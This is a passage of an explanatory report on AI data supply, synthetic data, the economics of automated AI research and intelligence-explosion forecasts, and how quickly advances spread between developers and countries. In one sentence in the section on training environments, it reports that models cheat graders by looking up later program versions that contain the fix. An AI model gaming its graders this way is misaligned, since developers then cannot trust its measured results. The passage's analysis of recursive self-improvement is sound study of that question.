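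The benefit of filtering did not appear to shrink as models grew, at least up to 6.9 billion parameters. The selection's lead over RefinedWeb, an older filtered collection, was about 6 points for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and about 7 points for one with 6.9 billion. Small models also ranked datasets in nearly the same order as large ones. The correlation with results at 6.9 billion parameters was 0.84 for the smallest models and 0.98 for those with 2.8 billion. A small laboratory can therefore identify good data by training only small models, though it might overlook an algorithm that helps only large ones.

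Improvements in data can overlap, just as improvements in algorithms do. Li and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources to a poorly filtered web collection raised the average score by 2.2 points, but adding the same sources to their own selection lowered it by 1.2.

The filter may also have simply found text that resembled the tests. Removing passages that overlapped with MMLU did not lower the score, so the models had not just memorised the answers. But text that looks like questions and answers is good practice for a test made of questions, and the same models were weaker at code and mathematics. This fits the exam-practice argument better than the idea that some text is higher quality for every purpose.

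### How much human text is left?

All this filtering draws on a limited supply of text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, after adjusting for quality and for the benefit of training on text more than once. Epoch AI, where they did the work, gives a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The researchers expected developers to use all of this text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or sooner if they trained models on far more text than is compute-optimal.

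If datasets kept growing about 2.5-fold a year from the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used in 2024, they would exhaust a stock of 300 trillion in a little over three years. A stock of 100 trillion would last about two years and one of 1,000 trillion about four and a half, so even this wide interval changes the date by only about two and a half years.

Strict filtering brings the limit closer. Li and colleagues reduced their 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, so a run of 15 trillion tokens would have to go through the selection four times. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes the shortage with a ratio:

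α = text available / text that the compute-optimal run needs

A developer that has more text than its training run needs can use more compute without running short. Under Chinchilla scaling, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as much text. A developer that had already used all the available text would then have only about 10% of the text it needs. Repeating the text helps at first, but the returns diminish after a few passes.

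New text keeps appearing. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites GitHub's count of 7.38 billion code changes in September 2026, more than five times the count a year earlier. But people now write much code with AI systems, so some of this growth is synthetic data.

### Can models write their own training text?

The most common way to make synthetic text is to have a model rephrase existing pages instead of inventing new ones. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, explains that this takes less compute because the original page supplies the knowledge and a small model can do the rewriting. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a simple version in which a model rewrites each web page several times as a Wikipedia-style article, and the developer mixes the results with the originals. In the paper's experiment, the rewritten articles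 averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the source pages.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested synthetic training data at Meta with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse. Rephrasing the text with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably help.

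The 5- to 10-fold figure probably overstates what a leading developer would gain. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, and they described one of their rephrasing styles as similar to aggressive filtering. A developer who already filters well presumably has part of that gain. The results also became less favourable to synthetic text as models grew. When the researchers extended their curves to larger models, a mixture with two thirds rephrased text did slightly worse than one with a third, and the benefit of adding textbooks seemed to shrink.

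Some researchers fear "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues found no sign of this with rephrased text, but they did find some of the patterns the theory predicts with mixtures containing textbooks. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, whereas the theory is mainly about many rounds.

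Rephrasing human text can considerably increase the supply of training data, but it can't add many facts or skills that the original pages lack. To get those, developers have to pay people or let models practise.

### Paying for expertise and practice

Developers are paying for more reinforcement learning, in which models learn by practicing tasks. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that it accounted for more than half of the training work at the data company Scale AI, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies that sell environments for this practice.

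Barber and Denain found that a single training task usually costs $200 to $2,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. They also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. By that estimate, data and compute cost similar amounts, and a badly made task wastes the money spent on both.

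Most spending still goes to compute. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total expenses at $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for training and research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including data and salaries. Chinese developers also buy data, and the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), which relays reporting by Forbes.

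These sums do not measure how much data contributes. Much of the web text used in pretraining cost little to collect, but language models need it. Money is also not the main constraint on environments. The people Barber and Denain interviewed had more trouble managing experts and checking their work than finding them. Models often find ways to cheat, such as looking up a later version of a program that already contains the fix, so a grader usually needs many revisions. Tasks also become less useful as models improve, and developers may discard one once a model solves it about 70% of the time.

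How much data developers will need depends on how well a model's skills carry over to tasks it wasn't trained on. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell specialised datasets, thinks models generalise poorly and that most economically valuable skills barely appear in existing data. So he expects developers will need to spend more than $100 billion collecting more data. Ho has a commercial interest in that forecast. But Scale AI's head of reinforcement learning products, whose company also profits from demand for data, told Kantrowitz that models do generalise to some extent, with "fundamental limitations".

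### Would a shortage of data stop an acceleration?

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster, even without more chips. If much past software progress came from better data, a data shortage could undermine that forecast. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

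Forethought considers three kinds of data shortage. The first is a shortage of quantity, where researchers need more of the same kind of data. Forethought expects this to cause little trouble, because software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments.

The second is quality, which developers have so far raised mostly by finding or paying for the best human work. Once AI systems surpass human experts, they would have to produce better data themselves, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. Forethought thinks this is possible but harder.

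The third is coverage, which means adding data about skills and knowledge that the dataset lacks. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written many tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and the next model might understand the new design less well than the old one. Developers could generate the missing material, but this would take extra effort, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

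Forethought mainly argues that these handicaps slow every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

The argument depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If it doubled with each advance, the same three steps would each take 12 months, and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a one-off slowdown, but nobody has yet trained a series of models on data far beyond human quality to see whether the handicap grows.

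The 2026 experiment gives a rough idea of how large a one-off slowdown might be. Efficiency grew 1.24-fold a year with better recipes alone and 1.57-fold when the text improved too. On a logarithmic scale, progress without better text would have been about half as fast, which is close to Forethought's upper limit. However, the experiment used tiny pretraining runs and did not cover reinforcement learning.

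Forethought also expects AI systems to learn most other jobs quickly after such an acceleration, because by then they would need no more examples than people do. Four months of recordings from 1,000 people in an occupation would hold about 300 years of work experience. Companies might refuse to share such data, since it often gives them an advantage over competitors.

Forethought is less confident about the period before AI systems can do research on their own. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of how skilled researchers decide which experiment to run next. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build separate training environments for most parts of the job. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay automated research.

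## Could a new idea or automated research remove the need for more compute and data?

People who still expect a decisive step in AI usually imagine one of two things. A researcher might discover a way of learning that needs far less data than today's methods. Or AI systems might take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster on existing chips, much as Yudkowsky described in 2008. In either case, a developer could pull ahead without first outspending everyone else.

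### Is something fundamental missing?

Yann LeCun, whose team built the 1989 digit reader, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system must first learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan.

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, played a leading part in scaling up language models, but he now thinks scale is not enough. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research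 and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026.

Sutskever expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make models better without transforming what they can do, and he complains that the success of scaling led every company to try the same thing. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, quotes him saying that the field is going back to research, "just with big computers". So even a leading advocate of the idea that AI is missing a principle expects that whoever finds it will need a lot of compute.

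In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu described a growing belief among pretraining researchers that larger transformers and datasets were bringing diminishing returns. OpenAI's results don't fit that belief well, since its models' prediction error fell much faster from February 2026 than before. The results are compatible with Sutskever's view, because a model can keep getting better at prediction and still learn far less from each example than a person does.

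### The gap between models and people

Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) tried to measure this difference in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from his Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is the top of his range. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the difference is about 100,000-fold.

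Patel finds a similar gap in physical skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the teenager's 16 prior years of experience, Patel estimates that self-driving car companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

The comparison may be unfair, because evolution had already shaped the brain before the child heard a word. Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain the equivalent of a trained model. He compares its 3 gigabytes (closer to 0.75, at two bits for each of its 3 billion letters) with the terabytes that a leading model's parameters take up. Evolution more plausibly supplied something like the training procedure, and each child then learned the rest. Evolution also doesn't explain why teaching a model new skills remains so expensive after pretraining. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a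 single skill, while an educated adult can learn another programming language with far less teaching.

Children also take in information by sight and touch. Patel allows that all this might amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A total of 10 billion would reduce the 100,000-fold gap to 2,000-fold, and 100 billion would reduce it to 200-fold. But he points out that blind and deaf people receive much less of this information and are just as intelligent, so he doubts that it accounts for human ability.

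A third possibility is that today's models are simply too small. Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, compared with perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 shows how much size alone could help. When a developer divides compute between size and data in the best way, the two penalties satisfy

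0.34 × (406/N^0.34) = 0.28 × (411/D^0.28)

so the penalty for limited size is 0.82 times the penalty for limited data, and together they are 1.82 times the data penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty. Its data penalty could therefore be 1.82 times as large without raising the total error. Since that penalty falls as D^(−0.28), the model could manage with

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less data. Patel rounds this to 10. Even infinite size would thus close only a small part of the gap, and he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve altogether.

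The law describes one family of training methods, so this limit applies to those methods and not to neural networks in general. People learn from little data, which proves that it is possible but is weaker evidence that a machine could do it with little compute. A new algorithm might learn more from each example by doing much more computation on it, and a developer using it would need less data but more chips.

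### Can developers afford to ignore the gap?

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay also includes a good reply to its own complaint. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never repay the cost of training, but an AI developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. Much office work consists of common tasks, and a company can train a model on those directly, even if the training is wasteful. Patel thinks this approach will fall short in jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

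For those jobs, according to Forethought, the companies plan instead to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as people need. Forethought argues that an algorithm developed inside a data centre could still work on messy real tasks, because learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both games with the same algorithm. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also turned out to work for images, sound and robot control.

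That is a reasonable answer to the sceptic, but it assumes the automated researchers will succeed. Forethought concedes that nobody knows how much language models have improved at learning efficiently from data. Much of the measured gain may have come from better text rather than from improvements in how models learn, so past software progress is weak evidence that more research of the same kind would close the gap.

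So the view that present methods are enough depends largely on whether AI systems can speed up research without a matching increase in chips.

### How far can researchers replace experiments?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think the possibility deserves urgent attention from governments. The group includes the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They describe a loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who then improve the software further. They estimate that once a system reaches expert level at today's running costs, the chips of one leading developer could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with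 the thousands such companies now employ.

Whether a thousandfold larger workforce would produce a thousand times as much progress is another matter, because researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. Economists describe this kind of dependence with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A company that wants the same output at the lowest cost will then raise its compute per researcher by σ%. If the elasticity stays constant, research output is

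Y = [θK^ρ + (1 − θ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

This is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, where K is the compute available for experiments, L is research effort (from people or AI systems), and θ is the weight on compute.

Set K and L to 1 at the start and θ to 0.5, so that Y is also 1, and then increase only L. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

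As research effort L grows without limit, the second term disappears and output Y approaches 2, so unlimited effort can only double output. If the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5, and a thousandfold increase in effort raises output by a factor of √1,000, or about 32.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the effort | With 1,000 times | With unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
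| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

At any elasticity below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on output. But at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that a thousandfold increase in effort would still speed up research about 17 times. For the next few years, whether the true value is near 0.5 matters more than whether it is just above or just below 1.

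### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure it. They collected staff numbers, wages, computing prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. If each company chose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

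where w is the wage of a researcher and p the price of a unit of compute. The slope of a line through the data is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58, which would mean that research effort can replace compute easily.

They then tried a different assumption. Perhaps what researchers need is a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest models, so that experiments become more expensive as models grow. The number of such experiments is

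E = x × K/T

where T is the compute used to train the company's models and x allows for learning from smaller tests. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is equally informative, x is 1,000. With E in place of K, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Economic theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, where extra researchers without extra experiments achieve nothing.

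The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments still became more expensive.

The data don't show which of the two assumptions is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That makes K/T constant, so the second model estimates the effect of an input that never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the one-third figure "could be badly wrong". According to a later estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the elasticity doesn't change, but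 if the true ratio changed over the years, both estimates of the elasticity could be far off.

The more optimistic figure also varies with the data and method used. With only the years since 2020, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although this change moves the figure from above 1 to below it. By the table's method, a value of 0.89 would still allow a roughly 16-fold speed-up from a thousandfold increase in effort.

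### What experiments have cost so far

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute past discoveries required. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 and, for each one, added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fiftieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. A researcher can check those without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory use over a large cluster, required the equivalent of about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett found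 that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if no researcher could use more compute than GPT-2's training run did.

But newer innovations used far more compute. Among those that used a significant amount, total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The 2024 experiments on multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, used about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than was used to train GPT-3. If the trend continues, the typical figure in 2028 will be about 10²⁴ FLOP.

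These results fall between the two assumptions that Whitfill and Wu tested. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so the compute used in experiments has risen with the size of models, but more slowly. At those rates, a tenfold larger training run goes with experiments that use about four times as much compute. This is only a rough guide to what researchers need, because people tend to use the compute they have. Barnett also counted only published successes, which leaves out failed attempts, later full-scale tests, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret.

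Automated researchers might change the relationship by getting better at learning from small tests. In the second model, this improvement is a higher x, which has the same effect as buying more chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues consider better extrapolation from small tests plausible and call the evidence on compute mixed. Improvements whose benefits grow with scale would still be hard to judge from small tests.

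### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Even with plenty of compute, automated research could slow down because good ideas become harder to find. The returns to research effort, usually written r, measure the balance: r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. A common model of research makes this precise. Let A be software efficiency and R research effort, and suppose

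growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. When A and R both grow steadily, the growth rate of A divided by that of R equals λ/β, which is r.

Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is larger than 1.

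Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months, and progress slows.

Tadepalli collected estimates for several fields of AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
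| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Chan and colleagues use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about 18 months of full automation.

These estimates come from decades in which compute was also growing. Forethought, which generally expects an acceleration, warns that progress might have been half as fast if training compute had stayed constant, because some gains depend on scale. That would halve r, lowering the central estimate for language models to 0.95 and the other two well below that, so none of the three would remain above 1. Forethought concludes that this could very plausibly prevent a software-driven explosion.

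Tadepalli objects to the standard model for a different reason. The model treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and AI can do only some of them. Progress accelerates by itself only if the cost of running AI falls fast enough and AI takes over new tasks fast enough. If AI only became cheaper, the tasks still done by people would hold up research, and if it only took over more tasks, the same chips would have to do more and more of the work.

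To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. On his assumptions, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. He estimated the returns on automation at 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the returns on efficiency at 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above 1, but both intervals extend below it. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, which he stresses is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, and including it could only make a self-sustaining acceleration harder.

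### What the companies report

AI companies have the best information about automated research, and they publish selected parts of it. Chan and colleagues report two of Anthropic's figures. AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

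For the second figure, Anthropic divided its work into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. As Tadepalli notes, it published only the totals, so nobody outside the company can check the list or the individual ratings. Anthropic has acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites several more figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

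All these numbers are self-reported, and the companies have commercial reasons to appear advanced. The numbers also measure activity more than progress. More lines of code do not necessarily mean more discoveries, and a 100-fold increase may start from a tiny share. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

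METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence because outsiders carried it out. METR concluded that help from AI probably caused most of the company's recent acceleration. But Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout, so the study can't show what would have happened if its compute had stayed fixed.

### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, tried to answer this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They start with the smaller speed-ups available before full automation. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort improves the software. The loop sustains an acceleration if

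r × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The team set r at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both grown roughly threefold a year. It measured capability with Epoch AI's index, on which a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute adds about 6.5 points. To keep progress accelerating, those 6.5 points must in turn increase research effort by more than 2.7-fold, or about 15% a point.

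For comparison, the economists took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The economists consider even fourfold an overestimate, and a faster engineer does not speed up the experiments. They also combined a survey about Mythos Preview with a different model's score. On the other hand, 9% is an average since early 2025, and the most recent models probably add more per point than the earlier ones did.

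The conclusion is sensitive to the rate of software progress. Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training, is that efficiency has grown tenfold a year. If so, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7% a point, so the 9% would be enough. If r is only 0.5, because half of past progress depended on growing compute, the threshold is about 31%. Tadepalli likewise found that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all his other inputs combined.

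### Algorithms that need larger computers

The 15% threshold rests on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* presents an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose capability is A times T, except that any A above T counts only as T. Better algorithms then help only while A is smaller than T. If T is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the developer then doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400, because the extra compute also makes use of algorithmic improvements that had no effect before.

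Nobody has shown that real algorithms behave this way. The economists chose the formula to illustrate how, if gains grow with scale, a brilliant automated research team could achieve very little on old chips. The team's early results would also be easy to misread, since progress looks healthy until A reaches T.

A milder version of the same problem arises if AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute. If AI cuts one to almost no compute and leaves the other unchanged, efficiency doubles and then stops rising. The economists call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most with changes that are quick to check, such as faster code, and less with new network designs, which take longer to test.

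In one METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress roughly levelled off once they had spent a few thousand dollars. This suggests that running an AI researcher for longer, or running more copies, is not yet equivalent to hiring more people. However, the result comes from a single run on one small problem, and later models may do better.

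In practice, a company with rapidly improving models wouldn't keep its compute fixed. It could sell access to them and spend the revenue on more chips and data to improve the models further. An acceleration that began in software would therefore probably increase demand for chips, at least as long as more chips still made models better.

### What a short lead would be worth

If progress became self-sustaining, a small head start could turn into a large advantage. Two developers with the same chips might follow the same path three months apart, with neither able to copy the other. If software efficiency doubled every year, the leader's software would be about 19% more efficient than the follower's. If it doubled every month, the leader's software would be eight times as efficient as the follower's.

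The follower could still compensate with eight times as many chips if compute and efficiency remained interchangeable. The leader would also have to keep putting its discoveries into working models. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, and three months is the leader's entire head start in this example. To improve every month, the leader would need much shorter runs or repeated post-training of the same model, and nobody yet knows how much either can improve a model.

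## How quickly do advances spread between developers and countries?

A developer keeps its lead only until rivals can copy what produced it. Since 2023, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have usually been a few months behind the best closed models. Over the same period, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Rivals evidently copy a great deal, but some inputs spread much more easily than others.

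### What each channel carries

Algorithms spread through publication. Anyone could read the transformer paper in 2017 or DeepSeek's method for training reasoning models in 2025, and those with enough chips and data could try the ideas.

Open weights transfer more, because a trained model contains the results of its developer's compute, data and algorithms. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. They fit on an ordinary hard drive and take about an hour and a half to download at a gigabit per second. The recipient can run and modify the model but doesn't get the training data or learn how to build a better one.

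Staff who change jobs bring some of that knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. They move both to and from the leading developers, however. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions researchers who left OpenAI for the much smaller Mistral AI, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

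Developers can also rediscover an advance once they know it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information about it.

Distillation mainly transfers data from one developer to another. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that researchers favour it because it generates large volumes of training data automatically. The developer that uses it also gets some of the benefit of the first developer's compute. Followers can also buy data. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which vendors often sell more widely and far more cheaply a few months later.

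Thieves can take algorithms, data or model weights. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence agencies can say how much theft has contributed to any developer's progress.

Chips can't be copied the way methods and model files can. Only one developer can use a chip at a time, and few factories can make more. A developer that is behind can rent or smuggle chips, but it gets only as much compute as someone else gives up. It can therefore obtain last year's methods, and even last year's model, and still lack the compute to train a newer one.

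### How long the lags are

Besides Epoch AI, two government bodies have measured the lag: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

| Comparison | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
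| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| Two Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks, 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, published in October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

For its 2026 comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better on Epoch's capabilities index. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results and counted the models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

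This rule favors the follower because an open model that is probably worse can still count as having caught up. The noisier the scores, the shorter the measured lag. If the open model must have the higher central score, the lag rises from four months to six. The average gap of 8 points suggests a similar lag, since the frontier takes a little over six months to gain 8 points at 15 points a year.

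The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On tests that CAISI chose in advance, some of which were not public, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on contest mathematics problems, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, but 44% on a private software test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of an open model and so exaggerate the gap.

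AISI tested the models on 70 short cybersecurity problems, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours in total. On the short problems, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short problems. In the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a frontier model for cyber tasks even then. DeepSeek's lag on long tasks was therefore longer than the headline range.

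AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have gained ground. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, allowed an early comparison with this new generation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack on 20 on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

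Closed developers also keep some models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk's essay adds two months to the American lead to account for this, but that figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement.

### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

In the best-known case of fast copying, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. By contrast, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4.

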